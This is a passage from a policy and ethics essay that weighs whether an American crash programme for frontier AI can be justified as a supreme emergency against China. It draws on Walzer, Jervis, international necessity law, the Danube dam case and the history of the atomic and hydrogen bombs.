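Aloyo's point about delay does help the other side. While diplomats talk, Chinese companies may catch up, and an option open in 2026 may be gone by 2028. This is a reason to avoid talks without a deadline, but not a reason to avoid talking while American companies, which are ahead and have ample private money, carry on as they are.

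### Which kinds of spending pass

Applying the test to a budget means looking at each item separately and asking what a milder version would lose.

| What the money buys | Danger it adds | A milder option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, interpretability and biosecurity | Little, and some of it lowers the danger | None needed | Passes easily |
| Protecting networks and model weights | Little | None that works as well | Passes easily |
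| Tools for verifying limits | Very little | None | Passes easily |
| AI for science, such as the Genesis Mission | Little | None needed | Passes, but does little about China |
| Military use of existing models | Some | Fewer uses until testing is complete | Passes if testing comes first |
| Rewards for delivering the newest models within 30 days | More | The same models some months later | Fails in most cases |
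| Support for American open-weight models | More, since anyone can download them | Controlled access for researchers | Hard to justify by the threat from China |
| Computing centres and supply priority for frontier developers | Depends on the use | Priority for defence and testing | Unclear |
| A crash programme to reach AGI first | The most | Defence, verification and an offer of restraint | Fails on present evidence |

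Of current policies, the 30-day rule most clearly fails the necessity test. Waiting a few extra months for tests would do the armed forces little harm in peacetime, since American models are ahead of Chinese ones and many uses aren't urgent. The rule might pass the test for a particular tool, such as software that finds weaknesses in military networks before an enemy does. The Pentagon could make an exception for such tools and keep the tests for everything else.

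State support for open-weight models is harder to justify as a national-security necessity, because Chinese laboratories could download the American models too, so the money would do little to keep China behind. The House chairmen who want to support these models worry that developers around the world will build on Chinese ones if there is no American alternative. Providing an alternative is a reasonable commercial and diplomatic aim, and it might justify modest support on ordinary grounds.

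The same chips in a computing centre can train a more capable model or run safety tests on the current one, and the government could specify which in the contract. A DX supply-priority rating for security equipment and testing facilities would pass the necessity test, but one for the largest training runs would need the same defence as the crash programme.

The crash programme fails the necessity test because Washington hasn't yet tried offering restraint, the most important alternative in the comparison. The case for the programme would be stronger if Washington discovered that Beijing had refused a limit that inspectors could check, that Chinese laboratories were close to overtaking American ones despite the shortage of chips, and that a Chinese lead would be permanent. Congress could prepare for that possibility by securing sites and electricity without starting the training. Beijing might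 find even those preparations alarming, so Washington would have to tell it what would trigger the training.

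## When both rivals plead the same emergency and help to cause it

A Chinese official could make Washington's case for a crash programme with the names swapped. The official would argue that the Americans are already ahead, that they have offered no limit inspectors could check, and that their lead may become permanent, so China must hurry. If both governments act on this reasoning, each helps to create the danger it cites.

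### The plea in Beijing's hands

Bellamy points out that every nation at war believes it faces a supreme danger, and that the Hutu and Bosnian Serb killers of the 1990s also insisted they were protecting their own nations. *Contemporary Terrorist Organizations and the Threat to Michael Walzer's Defense* (2009) argues that Walzer's case is broad enough for terrorists to use, although he meant to exclude them. China would not have to stretch the doctrine to use it, because Walzer wrote it for political communities like China.

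If Beijing applied Walzer's two conditions to itself, it would have a stronger case than Washington on imminence, because the United States already leads and Trump wants to turn that lead into dominance, while a Chinese lead is still a forecast. Beijing's case would be weaker on the nature of the danger. No American government has threatened to exterminate or enslave the Chinese people, and domination by a democracy would probably be less cruel than domination by a one-party state. Walzer requires both conditions, and neither government clearly meets both.

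Jeremy Waldron takes up this problem of neutral application in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*. He reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the conditions for ordinary restraint have failed, not as proposing to change the laws of war. This reading makes the doctrine much less useful to a government that wants a licence to act without restraint. It also suggests that the failure would affect both rivals, since neither will keep to limits that it expects the other to ignore. Leaders who took this reading seriously would try to repair the conditions for restraint before using their failure as a justification.

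The plea is also hard to limit to two countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each government may decide for itself that the danger justifies the risk, the least cautious one sets the risk for everybody, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". The combined risk is also higher than the risk each government accepted. If two governments each accept an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 percent.

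### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma. One state arms to make itself safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, and the first state ends up no safer. Robert Jervis gave the standard account in his 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". The pattern can arise even if neither side is greedy, because each government has to guess at the other's motives and a careful government prepares for the worse possibility.

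Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended mainly on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When attack has the advantage, a state that fears a decisive first blow has to arm early. When states can tell the weapons apart, one side can protect itself without alarming the other, for example by building fortresses, which can't be used to invade a neighbour. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike.

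Frontier AI does badly on the second point. A model that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can find them in a rival's, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. How AI does on the first point depends on the dispute over nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that a country with nuclear weapons can fall behind in AI and remain secure, neither rival has to panic. If superintelligence would be decisive, the dilemma is about as severe as possible.

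Defenders of the rivalry argument need to show that a lead in frontier AI would let its holder dominate everyone else. But the better they show this, the more reasonable it becomes for Beijing to fear an American lead and plead the same emergency to justify trying to prevent it.

Jervis did not think restraint was always the answer. In an earlier book he argued that a frightened rival becomes more dangerous when threatened, whereas an ambitious one becomes more dangerous when it meets weakness. The two can look much the same from outside, since both build weapons and say they are defending themselves. American officials who cite the 1930s assume that China is the ambitious kind. Their policy would be a mistake if China is the frightened kind, and except on Taiwan, the evidence from late 2026 doesn't settle which it is.

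### Whether the better cause breaks the symmetry

The obvious reply is that only the side in the right may plead an emergency. Lund describes Walzer's doctrine as a permission for nations fighting a just war, which would exclude an aggressor who starts to lose. Primoratz adds that in an extreme case the justice of a war might override the rules of conduct. Limiting the plea to the just side fits ordinary judgements about self-defence. A burglar who meets an armed homeowner may be terrified, but he can't shoot her and plead self-defence, because his break-in created the danger.

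To use this reply against China, Washington would have to identify the equivalent of the break-in. The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models is about a commercial wrong, and nobody thinks a country that steals trade secrets loses its claim not to be dominated. China's threat to Taiwan is much more serious, but it justifies helping Taiwan defend itself, not dominating China. China's treatment of the Uyghurs might justify sanctions, but an American AGI would do nothing for them unless Washington used it to coerce Beijing, which is what Beijing fears.

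Defenders can argue that America has the better government, because its leaders answer to voters and courts and China's don't. This is a good reason to think Chinese domination would be worse than American domination for most people, and it belongs in the weighing of harms. But it doesn't show that only Americans may protect themselves. The 1.4 billion people of China did not choose their government in a free election, so its faults are a poor reason to deny them protection from foreign control. America's advantage in government might not last either, because control of a dominant AI would pass to whoever governed the United States next.

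Showing that Washington is entitled to race and Beijing is not would make little practical difference. Beijing will still act on its own opinion of its rights, and Washington can foresee that. A Chinese response, justified or not, could shrink the benefit of American funding until it no longer outweighed the added risk of catastrophe. Washington should therefore consider the likely response even if it has a right to race.

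### Necessity in international law

Lawyers have argued for centuries about states that break rules in emergencies, including emergencies of their own making. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the modern position in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 25 says that a state may not plead necessity for breaking an international obligation unless:

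- the act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril; and
- the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation rules out that plea, or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

Article 25 excuses breaches of legal duties. No treaty forbids the United States to fund frontier AI, so Washington could ignore the article without breaking any law. It is still useful here as a careful statement of what a claim of necessity must include, written by people who knew how governments abuse the claim. When Bethmann Hollweg defended the invasion of Belgium in 1914, he told the German parliament that necessity knows no law. He left out nearly all the conditions in Article 25, which closely match the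 premises of the rivalry argument.

The plea is easiest to accept in cases like the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Oil was already threatening the coast. After other remedies failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Britain had not caused the accident, and the bombing endangered nobody else's essential interests.

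### Hungary and the Danube dams

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) is the best-known judgment on these conditions. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then communist, agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube to produce electricity, improve navigation and control floods. The larger power plant was planned for Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and a smaller one for Nagymaros in Hungary. The project became very unpopular in Hungary, and the government suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October, saying that the dams threatened wildlife, groundwater and Budapest's drinking water.

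The International Court of Justice readily accepted that a healthy environment was an essential interest, and said that an interest could be essential even if the state's existence didn't depend on it. But it found that Hungary had not shown a grave and imminent peril. Fear of a possible danger was not enough. A distant danger could count as imminent only if it was already certain and inevitable, and the damage Hungary feared would come from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were complete.

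Hungary also had other ways to respond, such as tipping gravel into the river to stop the bed from sinking or treating the river water before piping it to Budapest. These would have cost more, but the judges said cost did not settle the matter. Negotiations that might have changed the project were also under way.

The judges added that Hungary would have lost even if the emergency had been real, because it "had helped, by act or omission to bring it about". Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, asked to slow the work down in 1983, asked to speed it up in early 1989, and stopped three months later. The court also held that a state is not the sole judge of whether it faces a necessity, and that its duties revive as soon as the necessity ends. Even if the plea had succeeded, Hungary would not have met its obligations, and it conceded that it would still owe compensation.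 This is close to Walzer's view that a leader who rightly breaks a rule still owes something to the victims.

The rivalry argument would struggle before the same judges. Chinese domination through AI is a possible danger that depends on several uncertain steps. Brose's claim that a lost lead may be "never recoverable" would meet the test only if losing the lead were certain. The condition about other means is stricter than Lazar's account of necessity, under which a defender may choose a riskier option if it averts enough extra harm. A programme that raised the risk of human extinction would also threaten an essential interest of the international community as a whole. The commission's earlier draft, which the court applied, did not mention such interests.

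The case offers only limited comfort to people who fear AI. Hungary, the cautious party, stopped a project because it feared damage that scientists couldn't yet measure, and the court held it to its treaty. A government that broke a trade treaty to block a rival's AI, arguing that the system might escape control, would face the same demand for proof.

### How much contribution is too much

Diamond argues in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution* (2021) that almost no state could satisfy the last condition of Article 25, which requires that the state did not contribute to the emergency. The commission counts only contributions that are "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral", which gives judges wide discretion.

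After Argentina's economy collapsed at the turn of the century, foreign investors brought claims and Argentina pleaded necessity. Diamond shows that only two of the tribunals that considered the plea found that Argentina had met the condition that a state must not have contributed to the emergency. One of them, in the *Urbaser* case, accepted that years of policy had left the country vulnerable but found no causal link to the crisis itself. The *National Grid* tribunal found that similar policies had "created a fertile ground for the crisis to develop". The *Impregilo* tribunal thought that even slight fault could count, and blamed a long failure to control public spending. In the *Enron* case, a review committee considered the most literal reading, on which any causal link would defeat the plea, even if it was small and the state was blameless. The committee annulled the tribunal's award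 and criticised the tribunal for letting an economist's opinion settle a legal question.

Under the literal reading, neither AI power could ever plead necessity, because both have spent years building the technology. That seems too harsh, since governments change and a people shouldn't lose all protection because an earlier cabinet made a bad decision. Diamond's objection is therefore a good one against an all-or-nothing rule, but it doesn't rule out one under which a larger contribution to the emergency weakens the plea more. Applying that rule would require knowing how much each side has contributed.

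### Who has been spurring whom

The evidence is clearest that Chinese progress spurs American policy, because American officials say so. The congressional commission gave competition with China as its reason for an AGI programme, and the White House cited Chinese research spending when it proposed to redirect university money. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Officials may cite China to win support for things they wanted anyway, so these statements are better evidence of how they justify the spending than of what caused it.

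Chinese documents are less explicit about motives, and timing is weaker evidence of them. The State Council published its AI plan in July 2017, nine months after the Obama White House published a national AI research strategy. Between the two, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie. China may have been responding to these events, but it had been trying to catch up with foreign technology for decades and might well have adopted such a plan without them.

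The effect of export controls is easier to trace. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in 2024 China set up a 344-billion-yuan chip fund. It was the third such fund, after one of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and another of about 204 billion in 2019. The funds had already grown by almost half before the 2022 controls, and then grew by more than two thirds. So the controls probably enlarged a programme that China already had.

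U.S. export controls also seem to have slowed China's work on AI models while giving its chipmakers a guaranteed market. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company was short of advanced chips, not money. Weak Chinese demand for the Nvidia chips that Washington now allows suggests that the chipmakers' gain is hard to undo.

Public spending on frontier AI is so small beside private investment that it has probably done little to spur China so far. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, describes military AI as a contest in which each country speeds up for fear of falling victim to the other, but he thinks that competition among Silicon Valley companies drives much of the race. He also argues that Beijing's plan for global AI governance, like Washington's action plan, mentions safety while promoting the country's own technology and standards.

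Talk of a race may matter more than the spending. Rendall and colleagues think China might feel compelled to race to superintelligence if the American story of a race takes hold, but this is a prediction and nobody has measured the effect. On the available evidence, Washington has contributed substantially to China's drive for its own chips, and China's progress has given Washington its main public reason to hurry. There is no good evidence that American policy has already caused a Chinese race to AGI, mainly because there is little evidence of such a race. An American crash programme could start one, and the United States would then have caused much of its own emergency.

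### Starting a race and answering one

Rivals can each claim to be responding to the other because they date the start of their race differently. This makes it hard to give more latitude to the state that responds than to the state that starts, though doing so seems natural. Before the First World War, Germans could say that they were building battleships because Britain already had the largest navy in the world, and the British could say that they were building more because of Germany's naval laws of 1898 and 1900. In 1909 the British government's fear that Germany was secretly speeding up, which turned out to be greatly exaggerated, led it to order eight of the new dreadnought battleships instead of the four it had first planned.

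The Danube case shows that being wronged doesn't justify every response. After Hungary stopped work, Czechoslovakia designed a substitute, Variant C, that it could run from its own side of the river. In October 1992 it dammed the Danube and took 80 to 90 percent of the water for its own canal. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute, argued that this was a lawful countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal step that a state may take against one that has wronged it.

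The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had acted wrongfully first and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. But a countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, and Czechoslovakia's was not, because it took most of a shared river. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), Czechoslovakia was entitled to prepare Variant C but not to put it into operation. Both countries had to compensate each other and negotiate in good faith.

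The same distinction between preparing a response and using it applies to AI. If China began an undeniable crash programme, the United States could go beyond preparing and perhaps match the programme step by step. That would not entitle it to seek permanent dominance, just as Hungary's breach did not entitle its neighbour to take control of the river. No one has yet shown that such a Chinese programme exists, so an American crash programme would start a race to AGI, even if it were also the latest move in a longer contest over technology.

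### What a state that helped to cause the emergency may still do

Suppose a man lights a campfire in a dry forest and loses control of it. His daughter is trapped, and he can save her only by burning a strip of a neighbour's land to stop the flames. He should probably do it, because the girl did nothing wrong. But he must pay for the land, he deserves blame for the whole episode, and he ought to take more risk himself than a stranger would have to. If he could save her by putting out his own fire, it would be wrong to burn the land.

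A government's contribution to an emergency works in much the same way. The government may still protect people who are in real danger, so the strict wording of Article 25 goes too far as a rule of ethics. Its contribution mainly affects the question of alternatives. If the danger comes partly from a state's own programme, then changing the programme is one of the remedies, and the state can't claim to have no alternative until it has tried that. So Washington's plea would be weakest at the beginning, when it could still decline to start, and stronger later, when Beijing was racing and would no longer believe an American promise to stop. Leaders shouldn't gain by rushing to that later stage, so they remain responsible for reaching it.

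Helping to cause an emergency weakens an excuse more than it weakens a permission. On Orend's view, a state acting in a supreme emergency has an excuse, because it acts wrongly but under duress. English criminal law denies the defence of duress to someone who freely joined a violent gang that then threatened him into a robbery. A government that voted for a race after years of warnings about how its rival might respond would be in the same position as the gang member.

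Each rival also acquires a duty to offer, before it goes further, a way out that the other could accept. The duty is heavier for the one that is ahead, since it can pause for a while without falling behind. In April 1991 Hungary proposed to suspend all work on the Danube while experts studied the effects, but Czechoslovakia insisted on studies without a suspension. The following January, Czechoslovakia said it would stop if experts found that the harm outweighed the benefits, but it refused to stop while they studied the question. Talks in Brussels ended on 22 October 1992, and Czechoslovakia began to close the river the next day.

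An American offer to discuss safety while the largest training runs continued would invite the same result, as would a Chinese demand that American companies stop first. Both governments would have to slow down on the same date, with inspectors checking both, while they negotiated the rest.

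## The atomic bomb as a precedent for emergency weapons spending

The United States has twice paid for a catastrophic technology because it feared that a rival would get it first. In 1942 it set out to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and in 1950 it set out to build a hydrogen bomb before the Soviet Union did. Historians have since learned what the rivals were doing, so we can check whether the fear was right and what the government did when it was wrong.

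### A race with a rival that had stopped

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion, or about $28 billion in 2025 money. NIST's *The Physicists in the Basement of the High Castle* recounts that fear of a German bomb spurred the project. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had split uranium in 1938 and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, was working for the Nazi government.

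By the end of 1942, the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built a large industrial programme, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Allies did not know this, and the United States spent most of the Manhattan Project's money after the Germans had made that decision. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent a mission called Alsos to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one soon.

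The decision to start in 1942 was still defensible if a government is judged by the evidence it could have had, because nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been about as bad as anything Walzer had in mind. But the Alsos mission to investigate German nuclear research did not begin work until late 1943, when the uranium and plutonium factories were already going up. An earlier and more serious effort to find out what Germany was doing would have cost very little compared with those factories.

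Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come to the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with the British team. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt he was betraying an ally. He explains in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed for some months anyway because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned that they had given up, he resigned, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

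### Why the work went on

Rotblat asked some of his colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought all of these scientists had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

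The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes the project's gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon, and from a focus on Germany to a focus on Japan. Walzer condemns the eventual American use of the bomb against Japan, which had no atomic weapons.

In *In Defense of Realism*, Hendrickson defends the bombing of Hiroshima. He finds it hard to avoid concluding that the first bomb saved many more lives than it took, and he thinks that refusing to consider the consequences of not dropping it would have been as horrendous as the calculation itself. He still faults the US government for not telling Japan that it could keep its emperor, and for not allowing enough time after the first bomb. Even if he is right, nobody had funded the project to shorten the war with Japan. That argument needed its own examination,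 but the project never had to pause for one because the factories were already running.

A federal AGI programme could change in the same way. Suppose Congress adopted the 2024 proposal for a Manhattan-style programme to prevent a Chinese lead, and intelligence agencies found three years later that China had no crash programme. By then the American programme would have contractors, a large staff and a system close to completion, and officials could easily think of other uses for it. Groves's remark at dinner also illustrates a risk for the people doing the work, who might believe they were preventing Chinese domination while the officials in charge hoped the United States would dominate.

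### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years before most American officials expected it. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons, responded by reviewing its whole programme. In a memorandum reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission asked whether to develop a "Super" that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The Super, a hydrogen bomb, would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms instead of only splitting heavy ones. Its designers could make it as powerful as they liked, so long as something could carry it.

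The commission consulted its panel of scientific advisers, which J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired. Eight of its nine members met at the end of October, and all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. (The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad. He had written that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should not go ahead.)

The advisers did not oppose nuclear weapons. In the same report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) said that it was not satisfied with how much bomb material the country was producing, and it recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It objected to the Super partly on technical grounds, because nobody could find out whether the weapon would work without building and exploding one.

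The other objections were moral. The Super was too big for almost any military target, so deciding to use it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, the committee thought the weapon would carry the policy of exterminating civilian populations much further than the atomic bomb had. The advisers also worried about radioactivity spreading around the world. Oppenheimer (1949) and five colleagues concluded in the committee's report that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further in their own statement, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say so publicly and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United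 States could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors.

Supporters of the Super, including the physicist Edward Teller and several senators, replied that the Soviet Union would build one whatever America did. The committee had already considered this and did not think an American Super would deter the Soviets from building their own. It thought that if they used one, America's existing atomic bombs would be an adequate means of retaliation. James Fearon makes much the same argument about AI when he says that a country with secure nuclear weapons can safely come second.

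President Truman met his three advisers on the question for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. A State Department official later recounted that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. The advisers said they could, and Truman answered that in that case there was no choice. He announced the decision the same day. His question was about Soviet ability, but the rivalry argument also depends on what a rival intends and what else might stop it, and nobody had proposed Fermi and Rabi's pledge to Moscow.

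Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb in 1951, and in November 1952 the United States exploded a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller device that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The American lead lasted three years and did not give the United States dominance over any other country.

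Herbert York was the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government founded in 1952 to work on the hydrogen bomb. He later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advice Truman overruled had been basically correct. One fact in his favour is that two weeks after its first hydrogen test, the United States exploded an ordinary fission bomb more powerful than the device the Soviets tested the next year, so a pause would not have left the country defenceless.

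The evidence on the other side comes from the memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident. He wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and would have pressed on regardless. He was in a good position to know, and his team had started in 1948, well before Truman's decision. So Truman's supporters were probably right that the Soviets would go ahead, and York was right that the United States could safely have waited to find out. Both points matter for AI, but York's depends on the hydrogen bomb not being decisive, so it offers less reassurance to a defender of an AGI programme who believes that a few months' lead would be decisive.

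### An emergency that does not end

By 1967 the United States had more than 31,000 nuclear warheads. Each superpower kept the peace by threatening to destroy the other's cities. Walzer compares this to a police force that tries to prevent murder by threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer. Even if the police never carried out the threat and hated the thought of it, their readiness to kill innocent people would be immoral. He thinks people put up with nuclear deterrence because it is easy to live with. Those held hostage go to work and raise children as usual, and hardly anyone believes their government would carry out the threat.

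Walzer still accepts deterrence, because a country without nuclear weapons would be at the mercy of an enemy willing to use them. A side that obeys the rules in an ordinary war suffers a partial disadvantage that it can make up in other ways. The disadvantage against a nuclear enemy is absolute, so deterrence falls under the standard of necessity, at least for the moment. He concludes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition", but adds that governments must look for ways out of it and take risks to use them.

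A permanent emergency is hard to reconcile with Walzer's doctrine as he applied it to Britain, which he thought was permitted to bomb cities for about two years. He also set a lower standard of danger for deterrence. Bombing German cities required an evil like Nazism, but deterrence requires only that surrender would mean losing values central to a nation's independence. In his later essay, he raised the standard again and justified the risk of nuclear war by the risk of "totalitarian" subjugation.

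Hendrickson thinks this outcome was predictable. Walzer sets out to refute realism, which he takes to be the view that morality has no place in war. But realists mostly make the narrower claim that a state may do whatever it must to survive, and Hendrickson thinks Walzer ends up agreeing with them on that. Hendrickson also accepts the claim, but acknowledges that its abuses are "not accidental". States cannot be sure of surviving unless they are secure, so they tend to treat every threat to their security as a threat to their survival. He writes that during the age of deterrence, necessity seemed to express "a near permanent state of things".

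Hendrickson wrote that in 1997, when he believed the world had recently escaped. The Soviet Union had collapsed, but nuclear weapons remained, and nine countries now have about 12,000 warheads. Sagan notes in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* that America's Catholic bishops accepted deterrence in 1983 only as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament. More than forty years later, that transition is still not complete.

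A defender of Walzer can fairly say that governments kept the temporary permission he gave them and ignored the duty to find a way out that came with it. But the people who must decide that the emergency is over also have the weapons, the budgets and the advantage over other countries. If AI gave a government a decisive lead, its officials would have even more to lose by declaring the danger past.

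### Six arguments for getting the bomb

Governments that want nuclear weapons nearly always give moral reasons. Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, sorts these reasons into six arguments and finds only two at all convincing.

Some governments appeal to consistency, arguing that they should be allowed the bomb because America and Russia have it. Bass replies that one country's wrong does not entitle another to commit it, and that the argument has no stopping point. Mao applied it consistently and offered the bomb to Indonesia. Others appeal to national greatness, as Charles de Gaulle did when he called the bomb a means of sitting "at the table of the Great Powers". The objection is that the rest of humanity has no reason to run a terrible risk for France's prestige. An American official who wants to win the AI race because America ought to be first is making de Gaulle's argument,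 even if he calls it security.

Democracies often claim to be safer owners of nuclear weapons because their leaders answer to voters who would suffer in a war. Bass gives this some weight but points out that a nuclear crisis removes most of the advantage, because one person must decide in secret within minutes. Truman saw no need to ask Congress before he bombed Hiroshima. AI spending allows more democratic control, because a legislature can take months to consider a budget, but that benefit would be lost if the programme were secret.

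Some also claim that nuclear weapons keep the peace. In one well-known model, the chance of war between states falls to zero when every state has them. Bass is more doubtful, because countries without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear powers five times. Argentina invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973. He also objects that the claim accepts a small chance of annihilation to avoid a larger chance of ordinary war, when nobody knows those odds.

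Self-defence is a better argument. Pakistan's army is far smaller than India's, and Israel long feared that its neighbours would attack together and destroy it. In 1996 half the judges of the International Court of Justice thought that a nuclear threat might be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. But Bass thinks some governments, such as North Korea's or apartheid South Africa's, are not worth defending with nuclear weapons. A state that builds a bomb also frightens its neighbours into building their own. And a state may not claim that it has no alternative until it has seriously tried to make peace. Bass thinks Pakistan has not done so in Kashmir, nor Israel with the Palestinians. He concedes that disarming can also go badly. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for a Russian promise to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

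The remaining argument is supreme emergency. Bass accepts it in principle but says that governments can misuse it by invoking it too early, since a state that fears a future emergency will want to start building now, or by keeping the weapons long after the emergency has passed. Both mistakes are easy to imagine with AI. He also doubted that either Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping posed a greater threat than Napoleon, whom Walzer had already ruled out as a supreme emergency. He wrote this two years before Putin's full invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed some readers' minds about Putin but does not affect his point about Xi.

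### Bass's standard applied to AI spending

Bass uses these criticisms to set a deliberately strict standard for the "least bad" country to acquire nuclear weapons. He thinks every strategic arsenal would probably fail it, though Israel's comes closest to passing. The table restates his conditions for a state that funds a crash programme in frontier AI.

| Condition for nuclear weapons (Bass) | Condition for a crash AI programme | The United States in late 2026 |
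|---|---|---|
| Defence against a radical foe in a supreme emergency | A rival that is close to decisive AI and likely to use it to subjugate others | Not shown; Taiwan has the strongest claim |
| Other reasonable options exhausted | Better security, chip controls and an offer of limits that inspectors can check | Partly tried; no such offer made |
| Accountability at home | Votes in Congress, with a published estimate of the risk | Congress votes on money, but nobody has published an estimate |
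| No blackmail or self-promotion | No use of a lead to coerce other countries | The stated aim is dominance |
| No help to others in getting the weapon | Models that spies cannot steal | Security below the level that would keep out a leading state |
| No destabilising weapons or postures | No programme that looks like preparation for a disabling first strike | A secret crash programme would look like one |
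| Active work to disarm once the danger passes | An end date and a plan for what happens then | None |

The wish for dominance is the clearest failure because it is declared policy and can be judged without guessing about China. The condition about helping others also fits AI surprisingly well, because China might steal the models.

Bass expects governments to object that they cannot wait for a supreme emergency to start building a bomb, because building one takes years. He answers that waiting is easier for a country like Japan, which already has an industry that could make the material for a bomb. The United States is in a similar position in AI, because its companies already have the engineers and the chips. The objection would be stronger for a country with no AI industry.

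Sagan and the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis propose a "nuclear necessity principle" that also carries over well to AI. Under it, the armed forces may not plan to use a nuclear weapon against any target that a conventional one could destroy. The AI equivalent would forbid the Pentagon to pay for a more powerful model when one it has already tested can do the job. A department could apply this rule to each contract without settling any argument about superintelligence.

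### What an end date would look like

Goudsmit's finding in November 1944 changed almost nothing, because nobody who could stop the Manhattan Project had to respond to it. Congress could require a response in the law that funds an AI programme. It could authorise the money for a year or two, state the danger the programme is meant to avert, and let the funding lapse unless both houses vote again. Officials who wanted to use the programme for something else, as the Manhattan Project's leaders did when they turned from Germany to Japan, would have to ask for new authority.

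Each vote would need an up-to-date estimate of how close the rival is, which is what Alsos was sent to find out. Intelligence agencies could report whether China had a crash programme and whether its best models were overtaking American ones. A separate panel of scientists could report on the danger of the technology, as Oppenheimer's committee did. His committee's advice remained secret while Truman was deciding, so the public could not weigh it. An AI panel could publish its conclusions and keep only the sensitive details classified.

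Its members would also need protection, because scientists who remember how earlier dissenters were treated will hesitate to advise a president to stop. When Rotblat asked to leave, the security chief at Los Alamos produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the reports were fabricated, but the chief still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that a government lawyer pressed Oppenheimer at a 1954 hearing about a sentence saying that the hydrogen bomb should never be produced. The Atomic Energy Commission then took away his security clearance, partly because he had opposed the bomb.

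An expiry date does not guarantee that emergency measures will end. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it, because renewal takes only a notice from the White House. Emergency funding should therefore stop by default. Reviews can also lead to more spending. On the day he approved the hydrogen bomb, Truman ordered a review of American strategy, and the officials who wrote it recommended a huge military build-up.

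Supporters of a crash programme will object that China could simply wait for the end date to pass, but Congress can renew the money if the danger remains, and Beijing would know that. An end date might help, since a rival that expects the programme to end has less reason to start its own. The law should also specify what happens when the programme ends. The government could turn the computing centres over to safety testing, cancel any priority the programme has in the supply of chips, and lock away or delete the most dangerous models.

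### Where the comparison breaks down

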